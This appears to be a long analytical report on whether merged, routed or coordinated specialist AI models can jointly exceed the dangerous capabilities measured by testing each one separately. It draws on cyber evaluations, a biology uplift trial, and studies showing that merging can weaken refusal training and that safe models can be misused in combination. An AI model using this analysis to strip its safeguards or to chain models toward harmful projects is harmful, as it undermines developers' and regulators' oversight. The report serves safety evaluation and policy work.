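The 96% came almost entirely from a shortcut. The model could link its own knowledge to text in the prompt, but not to knowledge in the adapter, even though both kinds of knowledge were stored as weights. When the base model supplied the first fact, the model usually gave the intermediate answer and stopped. Balesni and colleagues had more success linking a newly trained fact to one from original training, so how the knowledge is added probably matters. The adapter experiment also joined one adapter to its base model rather than merging two specialists.

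*Latent Merger*, a November 2026 paper, combined adapters made from separate documents. It trained a component to merge the adapters, using questions that each needed only one document. On questions that needed two, the component did no better than averaging the adapters. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, practice at using each piece of knowledge alone didn't teach the model to use the pieces together.

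### Whether the 64% estimate holds

For the 64% estimate to hold, both skills first have to survive the merge, and this can fail even when the average score rises. Suppose *u* and *v* are the weight changes that make a model better at mathematics and at code. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, split the effect of adding both changes on the loss for either task into three parts:

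total change = effect of *u* + effect of *v* + interaction

Even if the interaction is zero, *v* may harm mathematics more than *u* helps it. Ji and colleagues tested this with "experts" made by randomly changing a model's weights slightly and keeping the changes that helped. Averaging the best expert for each of two tasks improved both tasks only 27% of the time, although the average score over the two tasks went up. Trying up to 50 selected merges for each pair raised this to 53%. These experts brought gains of only a point or two, so the percentages may not apply to real specialists. But the researchers also warn that a larger group of experts may be incompatible even if every pair in it is compatible, and this does apply to real specialists.

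If both skills survive, the model still has to connect them. Let *h* be the chance that it does so correctly. The chance of completing the task is then 0.8 × 0.8 × *h*. The original estimate assumed that *h* was 1, but in the experiments it ranged from almost 0 to almost 1. Balesni and colleagues' models recalled each fact almost perfectly, so if *h* had been 1, they would have answered the linked questions almost perfectly too. Their immediate answers were no better than chance. In Chen and colleagues' best case, 95% of answers were correct, so *h* must have been at least 0.95, which would lower the 64% only to about 61%. If *h* were below 0.25, the combined model would do worse than the 16% that either parent manages alone, assuming the parents have no trouble connecting their own skills.

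None of these experiments tested whether the two steps are independent, but they show that the link between the steps can matter far more. 64% is a reasonable estimate when the model can work through the task in written steps and has practiced that kind of reasoning. When the task requires combining two specialists' knowledge in a single step, the separate scores are a poor guide, and only a test of the whole task can show what the merged model can do.

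## Is merging needed, or is it enough to use the specialists side by side?

Most of the losses described so far come from combining several models' changes in one set of weights. Someone who has downloaded three specialists can avoid those losses by leaving each one unchanged. This is why routing beat averaging on Gilestro's hard tasks. Using models side by side also doesn't require a common base model or public weights, which is why *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) coordinates models instead of merging them. Separate models also have to write out their intermediate results, and doing so helped the models in Balesni and colleagues' study link facts they had learned separately.

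The objections to using specialists side by side are mostly practical. Someone has to decide which model gets which piece of work. Each handover can lose information or pass on a mistake. Several models also take more storage, and often more computation, than a single merged model. How serious these problems are depends on whether the system only chooses a model for each question or also divides the work among several models.

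### How well routers choose

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using two pools of models, one of 13 leading models from 2025 and one of 20 small models with about seven billion weights each. The tests differed between the pools, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| | 13 leading models | 20 small models |
|---|---|---|
| Model picked at random | 53.5 | 48.8 |
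| Best single model | 66.0 (GPT-5) | 68.0 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Best router | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| Best model for each test | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Best model for each question | 85.7 | 91.6 |

The best router in both pools sorts questions into 64 groups by similarity and chooses a model for each group. With the leading models, it scored at least 97% as high as the best model on each of the ten tests. GPT-5 was the best model overall but fixed only 17% of the faults in a test of real software repair. The router fixed 35%, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at that task. Few weight merges of such different models would be likely to preserve so much of their performance. The router can also send some questions to cheaper models, and one setting matched GPT-5's average score at 31.7% lower cost.

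A router can score lower than one of the models it chooses from. OpenRouter, a commercial service, averaged 49.7 on nine of the tests, while GPT-5, one of its available models, averaged 65.6 on its own.

The last row of the table is called oracle routing. It is the score a router would get if it always knew which model would answer correctly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, define it for *N* questions as

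oracle score = (1/*N*) × sum over questions of max(*Y*₁, *Y*₂, … *Y*ₖ)

where *Y*ᵢ is 1 if model *i* answered the question correctly and 0 if it didn't. A question therefore counts as solved if at least one model solved it. A router can't beat this score by choosing alone, because it has to submit one of the models' answers.

Real routers fall far short of the oracle. Lu and colleagues tested 21 methods on five sets of questions, and the best were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below it. They attribute this gap to routers learning mostly how good each model is in general. Questions that only a few models can answer require finer judgement, and although these were a minority in every set, they accounted for between 53% and 81% of the gap. Using a larger, better-adapted router and increasing the training data from 23,000 questions to 302,000 raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The router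 still had the basic difficulty of choosing a model before seeing any of them attempt the question.

This is less of an obstacle for someone with three specialists in different fields. The best routers in Li and colleagues' comparison scored close to what using the best model for each test would achieve, so choosing by subject is fairly easy. A person can do it without software by sending laboratory questions to the laboratory specialist. It is harder to spot a question that looks ordinary but only one model can answer. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, the best router was correct only 25% of the time.

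The oracle score also overstates a group of models' ability, because it counts lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. Lucky guesses may explain why the small models' oracle score on GPQA Diamond was 97.0 when the best of them scored 59.3. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for a similar bias in early work on oracle routing.

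How much of the gap is luck depends on how different the models are. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of a seven-billion-weight model that differed only in their random choices. The oracle appeared to beat the best copy by 0.113, but random variation alone could produce 0.096 of that. In a control where the models had real and predictable specialities, a router recovered about half of the gap. Lu and colleagues checked for luck in nine different models by asking each question ten times and taking the majority result. About 93% of the gap remained. Specialists in separate fields should be more like those nine models than like the five copies.

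### Beating the oracle by dividing the work

A system that splits a task between models can do better than oracle routing. In the earlier two-step example, specialists A and B each complete the whole task 16% of the time. Even with perfect foresight, a router that has to give the whole task to one of them succeeds at most 32% of the time, or 29% if their successes are independent. Giving step X to A and step Y to B raises the success rate to 64%.

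Checking can raise the success rate further. Suppose a checker catches half of the failures at each step and never rejects good work, and the specialist retries each caught failure once with the same 80% chance of success. Each step now succeeds 88% of the time, and the whole task 77%. Voting helps in a more limited way, because it can only select an answer that one of the models gave. If three models each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. That is better than any one model, but it can't beat an oracle that picks the correct answer whenever at least one of the three models gives it.

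Sakana AI, the company behind the Japanese mathematics merge, has built two systems that learn to divide work among models. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-weight model, the Conductor, to write plans for larger models to carry out. For each of up to five steps, the Conductor writes an instruction, names the model that should follow it, and lists which earlier answers that model may see. For one programming problem, it assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to turn it into working code. The team trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning on 960 problems with known answers.

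| Test | Best single model | Conductor |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 99.0 (GPT-5) | 99.4 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 93.5 (GPT-5) | 94.1 |
| RLPR, general reasoning | 42.2 (GPT-5) | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 82.9 (GPT-5) | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025, hard competition mathematics | 90.8 (GPT-5) | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench, practical programming | 37.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 37.9 |
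| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 |
| Average | 74.8 (GPT-5) | 77.3 |

The Conductor beat the best single model on every test, but by small margins. Its 2.7-point lead on GPQA Diamond is about five questions. Using the best model for each test would average 75.8, so a little over half of the Conductor's lead over GPT-5 came from more than that choice alone.

The second system, Trinity, uses a much smaller coordinator, which adds fewer than 20,000 trainable weights to a ready-made language model. At each turn, the coordinator picks a model to plan, do the work or check it. The process ends when a checker accepts the answer or the turns run out. Trinity scored 86.2 on LiveCodeBench, while GPT-5, its strongest member on that test, scored 83.8 alone. When Trinity was limited to two turns, its score fell to 82.3. On three tests it hadn't been trained for, Trinity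 averaged 54.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 52.3.

Xu and colleagues also compared Trinity with the oracle score for its seven models. Trinity came close to that score on three of four tests but didn't clearly exceed it on any. This is consistent with the worked example, in which each specialist is bad at half of the task. GPT-5 and Gemini are strong generalists that can usually attempt every step, so dividing the work helps less.

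Weaker models seem to gain more from being used together. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version of the Conductor to work with whichever models were available, then limited it to openly released ones. With these, the Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, although the open models were generally much weaker. The test restricted how much each model could write, which probably favoured a team that could spread its work over several steps. Even so, this result is the closest to the worry about combining specialists, because a group of models that anyone can download outperformed a stronger model outside the group.

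### What handovers cost

The largest study of teamwork among AI models found that it hurts about as often as it helps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents (language models that work in a loop of taking actions and reading the results) with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. All the members of a team used the same model, so the study shows the effects of teamwork without any gain from combining different skills.

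| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Computer administration and similar tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in a game based on Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The change averaged −0.3% across every kind of team and task. Financial analysis was easy to divide, because one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. The game required moves in a strict order. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. It spent much of its effort on messages.

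A single agent also keeps a full record of what it has done, while a team has to compress its work into messages. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. Mistakes spread most in teams whose members worked alone and pooled their results, and least in teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

The researchers also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule is loose, because their formula explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations it wasn't fitted to, and the office tasks are an exception. But it suggests that teamwork will add less as individual models improve, at least when every member has the same skills.

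For specialists with different skills, handovers would have to be very unreliable to cancel the benefit. In the earlier four-step example, four specialists with perfect handovers complete the task 41% of the time, and one specialist alone about 0.6%. If each of the three handovers works 90% of the time, the team's rate falls to 30%. If each works half the time, it falls to 5%, still eight times the rate of a single specialist. The team loses its advantage only if each handover works less than a quarter of the time. These figures assume the task can be split cleanly into steps, and the game shows that some tasks can't be.

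### Different models or the best one repeated

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced a popular way of using different models together. Several models answer a question, and the next layer of models reads all the answers and writes improved ones. After a few layers, a single model writes the final answer. A team can also consist of one model used several times.

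*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) kept this procedure but took all the answers from the single best model. This beat mixing models by 6.6% on a test of general helpfulness and by an average of 3.8% on a range of other tests, including mathematics and academic knowledge. Using different models adds variety but often lowers the average quality of the answers, and the result was very sensitive to quality.

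Trinity's results are more favourable to mixing. When Xu and colleagues had one model fill all the roles, the best choice for each test compared with the full system as follows:

| Test | Best model in every role | Trinity with seven models |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 59.5 (GPT-5) | 61.5 |
| MATH-500 | 83.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 88.0 |
| MMLU | 90.7 (GPT-5) | 91.6 |
| RLPR | 43.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 40.7 |

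These scores are lower than the ones above because the researchers capped the length of answers. Mixing did better on three tests and worse on the fourth. A possible reason this differs from Li and colleagues' result is that Trinity learns when to use each model, while the older method collects answers from all of them.

Repeated attempts by one model can make up for a weak skill if someone can reliably tell when an answer is right. Specialist A succeeds at skill Y only 20% of the time, but with five independent attempts and a perfect checker it would succeed 67% of the time. Running a program can sometimes provide such a check, but many practical steps have no quick test, and repetition doesn't help with a skill the model lacks completely. In those cases, a second specialist is worth much more than another attempt by the first.

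### What merging still adds

Merging helps when a single step needs two skills and can't be divided. A merged model can use both skills in that step, as Prabhakar and colleagues' merged mathematics and code model did, while two separate models have to take turns. A merged model also runs on one computer without an outside provider, who could monitor the requests or withdraw the service. Kim and colleagues lost one of their nine models partway through their study when Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7. Someone who downloads every specialist avoids this risk but has to store all of them.

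For most tasks that can be written out as steps, though, merging isn't necessary. A rule that covers only merged weights would miss separate models doing the same work. There would be no combined weights for a regulator to find or a developer to test, and the coordinator can be as small as Trinity's or a person using the models in separate browser tabs.

A test of the whole group would need a good coordinator, because poor coordination would lead the evaluator to underestimate what the specialists could do together. Nielsen and colleagues trained a Conductor with three billion weights that learned to choose the same models as the seven-billion-weight version but scored lower because it wrote worse instructions.

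## Would testing each specialist separately reveal the danger?

Developers have a practical reason to prefer testing each specialist separately, because testing a whole group takes more work. Separate tests can reveal the danger if they score each specialist on every stage of a harmful project and someone combines the scores. Tests that record only whether each specialist finished the whole project can miss it.

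How much danger separate tests miss depends on what the project requires. Suppose it has three stages, all of which must succeed, and a different specialist is best at each. Suppose also that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the others, and that passing work between models causes no errors.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 80% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
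| Specialist B | 20% | 90% | 40% | 7% |
| Specialist C | 30% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Best specialist at each stage | 80% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| The same, with a very hard first stage | 5% | 90% | 70% | 3% |

Every specialist alone fails about nine times in ten, but together they succeed half the time.

In the last row, the first stage is so hard that even specialist A succeeds at it only 5% of the time. A alone would finish this project 0.6% of the time. The group would finish it 3% of the time, five times as often, but even perfect skill at the other two stages would raise that only to 5%. Covering more skills adds little here because the outcome depends on how good the group's best member is at the first stage.

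A success rate of 3% can still be dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat and nobody notices the failures. A hundred independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone can run a program a hundred times, but can't easily repeat months of laboratory work.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, a hard stage may require manual skill as well as knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including several at once. The models ran without safety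 classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure.

AI seemed to help most with the easiest core task, growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. Chance could explain that difference. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. But the harder stages limited how many people finished the whole sequence. In the AI group, 53 people grew cells successfully and only four finished. If all 77 had grown cells successfully and then finished at the same rate, about six would have finished, or 7.5%.

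At one of those stages, the models often gave wrong technical answers, and the AI group chose the right materials about as often as the internet group did. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make fewer such errors, so a specialist could supply knowledge that the general models lacked. It would help less with manual technique. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

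The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

The models date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than current ones. More recent evidence about biology comes from Anthropic, which judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, so a real project would have more stages at which to fail.

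### Long chains in cyber attacks

Breaking into a computer network also takes many steps, but AI models can attempt all of them themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well models do this on simulated networks. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4% of AISI's separate expert-level tasks but completed a 32-step simulated attack in only two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

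Small differences in reliability have large effects over a chain of 32 steps. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each one 95% of the time completes the whole chain about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the chain about 72% of the time.

A specialist that covers a few weak steps could therefore greatly raise the chance of completing the chain. Suppose a general model succeeds 99% of the time at 28 of the steps and 50% of the time at the other four, so it completes the chain about 5% of the time. A specialist that succeeds 99% of the time at those four steps and 80% of the time at the rest completes it about 0.2% of the time. If each model handles the steps it does best and nothing is lost in the handovers, together they complete it about 72% of the time. Testing each model separately on the full chain would make both look weak.

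The latest general models may not need such help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

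Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find. The network in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) didn't, because the institute wanted to know whether a model could discover a route by itself in a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Conditions favoured them in some ways. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no defenders were at work, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start.

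Each Astra model did the whole job alone, so testing that model by itself was enough to reveal the danger. The results are less informative about GPT-5.6 Sol, because a pass rate for the whole network can't distinguish between a model that is slightly unreliable at many steps and one that can't do a particular step at all. Partner models could have helped Sol a lot in the first case, but in the second only if one of them had the missing skill.

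Scores on different kinds of test can help. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the same two generations of model in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
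| Real systems, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrow tasks at least once, so it evidently had most of the separate skills. Yet it failed about two fifths of the complete scenarios and all the elite challenges. Better reliability might prevent many of the scenario failures. The failures on the elite challenges look more like a limit on peak skill, which a group of weaker specialists would be unlikely to overcome.

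The best models that people can download and merge are some months behind the leading closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, matched a leading closed model from February on a set of cyber tasks. If the gap stays at four or five months, any advantage from combining downloadable specialists may be brief, because a single downloadable model could soon do the same work. AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will reproduce the more recent jumps in ability.

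### Fraud and disinformation

Some harmful projects need neither a rare skill nor a long chain. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) covers disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, where much of the harm comes from doing fairly easy things many times. Puri broke each campaign into steps that produce text, images or audio, and estimated the computing power needed if every model had fewer than 30 billion weights. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware.

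These campaigns already use specialists together, with different models handling the text, images and audio. Testing each model's peak skill wouldn't identify the danger, because writing plausible messages and producing realistic voices are ordinary commercial uses. Puri cites experiments in which people spotted synthetic images or voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

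Small models are also improving fast. Using results for more than 5,000 public models, Puri found that the model size needed to average 35% on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Developers can tune models to do well on such tests. Puri also accepts that nobody has fully proved models this small could carry out every campaign. The study measures whether the computing power is available, and doesn't cover biology or network intrusion.

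### Ratings for one model at a time

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it judged that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Constantin reports that AISI's results support that rating for both Astra models. Anthropic's biology thresholds depend on what kind of person a model could help, and to do what. Several models together could also provide that help, but OpenAI and Anthropic each issued these ratings for a single model.

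If the three developers in the original example rated their specialists the same way, all three could correctly report a low risk. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself.

A rating can also go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Specialist A's 10% success rate in the first example is an accurate measure of its risk until somebody releases B and C. A developer who tests A before its release can't test it in combination with models that don't exist yet.

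### Whether refusals survive merging

A specialist may pass a safety test because it lacks a dangerous skill or because it has the skill but refuses to use it. Hong and colleagues removed safeguards before testing, as did AISI, so their results measure ability. When a model's low rating depends on refusals, the rating may not apply to a combination in which those refusals no longer work.

Safety behaviors can survive when models are combined. Morrison and colleagues' mixture of experts kept nearly all of its safety specialist's score, though only because they had included such a specialist. Weight merging is less predictable. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two specialists from a Google model with one billion weights. One learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and the other learned to rate medical requests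 on a four-level scale of harm. They merged the two in equal proportions using four standard methods, then repeated the experiment with a refusal specialist trained on far fewer examples.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Harm rated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Harm-rating specialist | 1% | 100% | 77% |
| Refusal specialist, 262,000 examples | 88% | 74% | 0.8% |
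| Merges with that specialist | 81–85% | 73–81% | 0.6–13% |
| Refusal specialist, 9,000 examples | 77% | 69% | 0.4% |
| Merges with that specialist | 29–69% | 79–92% | 0.4–20% |

In the first set of merges, the models kept almost all of their refusal behavior but nearly lost the ability to judge degrees of harm. A developer who measured only refusals would miss that loss. The merged models also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests.

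Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the difference in size between the two specialists' weight changes. The refusal specialist trained on about 29 times as many examples as the other specialist, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer. When the two specialists changed a weight in opposite directions, the refusal specialist's change was larger 73.5% of the time. The two sets of changes pointed in almost unrelated directions overall, so a general conflict between them doesn't explain the loss.

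When the specialists were trained on equal amounts of data, refusals became less reliable. Plain averaging lowered the refusal rate from 77% to 59%, and DARE followed by TIES lowered it to 29%. Harm ratings recovered only slightly, so the difference in the amount of training data wasn't the only problem. The refusal specialist also started out weaker in this experiment, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of data size.

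If merging tends to favor the largest changes, refusals may be weakened or lost in the merges that matter most for safety. A specialist trained for a long time in a technical field could easily have larger changes than a safety specialist. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test this case. They used one small model, and neither specialist had learned a technical skill. They cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, which found that one misaligned model can compromise the merged model's safety even when the others are aligned.

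Merging can also repair safety training. Song and Zheng describe methods that merge models to restore refusals lost in further training. Another method, LED-Merging, finds the units that matter most for safety and for task skill, and keeps conflicting changes to them apart. These methods help only if the person merging the models wants the result to refuse harmful requests.

Some protections are outside the model's weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in tests of attempts to get disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave its monitoring systems more context about the conversations of high-risk users. This monitoring covers only requests that pass through OpenAI's own service, so it doesn't cover work that a person does on downloaded specialists or through another company.

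### How many combinations there are

Directly testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 20 specialists, there are 190 possible pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more in total. Releasing one more specialist adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three.

Each group can also produce many merged models, as Sakana AI's search through 1,000 recipes showed, so testing one merge per group could easily miss a dangerous one.

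Whether it is practical to test every combination depends heavily on the kind of test. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 12 runs on AISI's network would cost about $2,000. Testing all 1,330 pairs and groups of three this way would cost about $2.7 million, which a government or large company could afford. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial for each combination would take more than 200,000 volunteers.

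Even testing every model separately may be impractical. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that requiring dangerous-capability tests for all models would overwhelm small companies, and that most of the tested models would plainly pose no risk. It recommends a cheap first filter to select the models that warrant expensive tests. Such a filter is even more necessary for combinations, because their number grows much faster than the number of models.

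### Estimating a group's ability from separate scores

One possible filter uses scores that separate tests can already provide. An evaluator divides a harmful project into stages, tests every specialist on each stage, and assumes that the group will do as well as its best member each time:

estimate = product over all stages of (highest score of any specialist at that stage)

For 20 specialists and three stages, this takes only 60 scores. The evaluator can then estimate the success rate of any of the roughly one million combinations without building it. In the first example, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%. An evaluator who looked only at the whole-project scores would have missed this risk.

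The formula assumes that the stages are independent. If successes tend to occur together, the true rate may be higher than 50%, but it can't exceed the weakest stage's 70% unless that score rises. When the first stage is very hard and its best score is 5%, the overall rate can't exceed 5%, so the evaluator should look for anything that might raise that score.

The estimate is cautious because it ignores the usual losses from merging models and handing work between them, but the combined system could still exceed it. A model can do better at a stage by checking its work and trying again, so the tests have to allow the same tools and as many attempts as a real user would have. A merged model can also outperform the best of the models it was made from when a single stage needs two skills, as Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model did. Evaluators should test such combined skills directly where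 a project depends on them.

Combining models matters least when one of them is already strong at every stage. By the same estimate, a general model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of three stages completes the project 73% of the time alone. Adding a specialist that reaches 95% at one stage raises this only to 77%. Testing the general model separately would already have shown that it was dangerous. Separate tests are most likely to miss the danger when the specialists have large weaknesses in different areas.

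For this to work, developers would have to test the same stages and share their scores. Publishing the scores could help a malicious person choose which specialists to combine, so sending the scores to a regulator or a testing institute would be safer.

An institute could check the estimate by giving a skilled team access to all 20 specialists together. If the models stay separate, this one test also covers every smaller group of them, since the team can ignore any model it doesn't need. Hong and colleagues' trial resembled this test because participants could choose among three companies' models, so it measured what novices could do with the whole set.

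No such shortcut exists for merged models, because adding a parent can make a merge worse. The merging experiments described so far measured ordinary skills, such as mathematics and code. Hong and colleagues and AISI tested general models, not ones merged from specialists. An evaluator therefore has to assume that a dangerous skill survives merging about as well as an ordinary one. That could be too pessimistic for a rare dangerous skill that took long training to acquire, since such skills seem to merge badly.

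### Predicting which merges will fail

An evaluator could narrow the search by predicting which merges will keep their parents' skills. Gilestro tested such predictions on 39 pairs of small specialists trained on puzzles and similar tasks, using 13 training set-ups run three times each. In some pairs, the parents had learned contradictory answers to the same questions. In others, they had trained for longer on different tasks, or had trained on the same questions without any contradiction.

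Before merging each pair, Gilestro gave both parents the same questions and counted how often their answers differed. Gilestro measured the damage from merging as the gap between the merged model's accuracy and the accuracy of using the right parent for each task. The best-parent estimate also assumes the right parent for each task, so the prediction indicates how far a merge is likely to fall short of that estimate.

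Pairs that disagreed more tended to lose more. The rank correlation was 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that ranking the pairs by disagreement also ranks them by damage. It was about 0.35 to 0.40 when Gilestro predicted each training set-up from the others. Gilestro detected no relationship between damage and the distance between the parents' weights. However, with only 39 pairs, the differences between the predictors weren't statistically significant, so the test doesn't prove that disagreement is the better measure.

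Counting only confident disagreements gave a correlation of 0.46, practically the same as counting all disagreements. Gilestro had expected confident disagreements to be more informative, since a parent that knows nothing about a subject may give a different answer without causing any conflict.

The choice of pairs can make a poor predictor look good. An early version of the test left out the pairs that shared questions. The best predictor in that version was how closely the parents' weight changes pointed in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation fell to 0.03 after Gilestro added those pairs. The measure had been detecting shared training data, which made the parents' changes more alike whether or not their answers conflicted.

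Measuring disagreement takes little testing because 20 sets of answers are enough to compare all 190 pairs. An evaluator could use it to decide which merges to build and test first, starting with those with a high best-parent estimate and little disagreement. A correlation of 0.45 is too weak to justify clearing the other merges, and someone could also retrain a damaged merge or use the parents without merging them.

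## Can training compute below a threshold add up to capability above it?

Training compute is much easier to measure than danger, because a developer can estimate it from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. A regulator who can't test every merge could add up the compute behind each one and look closely only at those with large totals. This would work if the law added the parents' compute together and the total were a good guide to what the merged model could do. Either condition can hold without the other. The law might count all the compute behind a merge that does no better than its best parent, or ignore most of the compute behind a merge that rivals a model trained with far more compute.

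### What separately spent compute is worth

Researchers test whether compute from separate training runs adds up by comparing a group of specialists with a single model trained on all the data, using the same total compute for each. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with eight kinds of text, including web pages and court opinions. They used half of the specialist group's compute to train a shared base model and divided the rest equally among eight specialists. They then ran the specialists in parallel and combined their predictions.

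The study measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The averages below cover 16 kinds of text, half of them new to the models.

| Weights in each model | One model trained on everything | Eight specialists together |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.5 | 19.8 |
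| 350 million | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| 750 million | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.3 | 14.6 |

Together, the eight specialists outperformed the jointly trained model at every size. Their larger combined number of weights doesn't fully explain this, because a group trained on data split at random instead of by subject did worse. Averaging the specialists' weights into one model also beat the jointly trained model, but this depended more on the shared base and worked best when the base had received 60–70% of the budget.

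In a larger test, 64 specialists with 350 million weights each matched the perplexity of a single model with 1.3 billion weights that had used 2.5 times as many chip-hours. This suggests that training specialists separately may achieve more than spending the same compute on one model. However, a legal threshold counts operations, not chip-hours. Specialists save chip-hours partly because their chips don't have to wait for one another, so the saving in operations may be smaller. The later specialists also started from averages of the earlier ones, which specialists from unconnected developers wouldn't do. And a model's perplexity on ordinary text can improve without the model gaining any rare skill.

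In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) tested practical skills instead. They trained separate copies of the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, then combined the copies into a mixture of experts and trained it on all the data. For comparison, they trained a single model of the original size on the same data.

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
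| Base model | 8.6 | 16.8 |
| Single model trained on all the data | 18.3 | 25.8 |
| Specialist in that subject | 29.2 | 36.0 |

Each specialist beat the single model in its own field, although the single model had trained on the same material and more. A likely reason is that the single model had to fit every subject into seven billion weights. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that their mixture achieved the best accuracy relative to training compute among the methods they compared, and that it beat Branch-Train-Merge on every task.

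A developer with the whole budget wouldn't normally use it to train such a small model, though. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 averaged 45.4 across the full set of tests without any of the extra training, slightly more than the single model's 44.5. It took about 1.5 times as much compute to train, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Comparisons that hold a model's size fixed therefore tend to favor the specialists.

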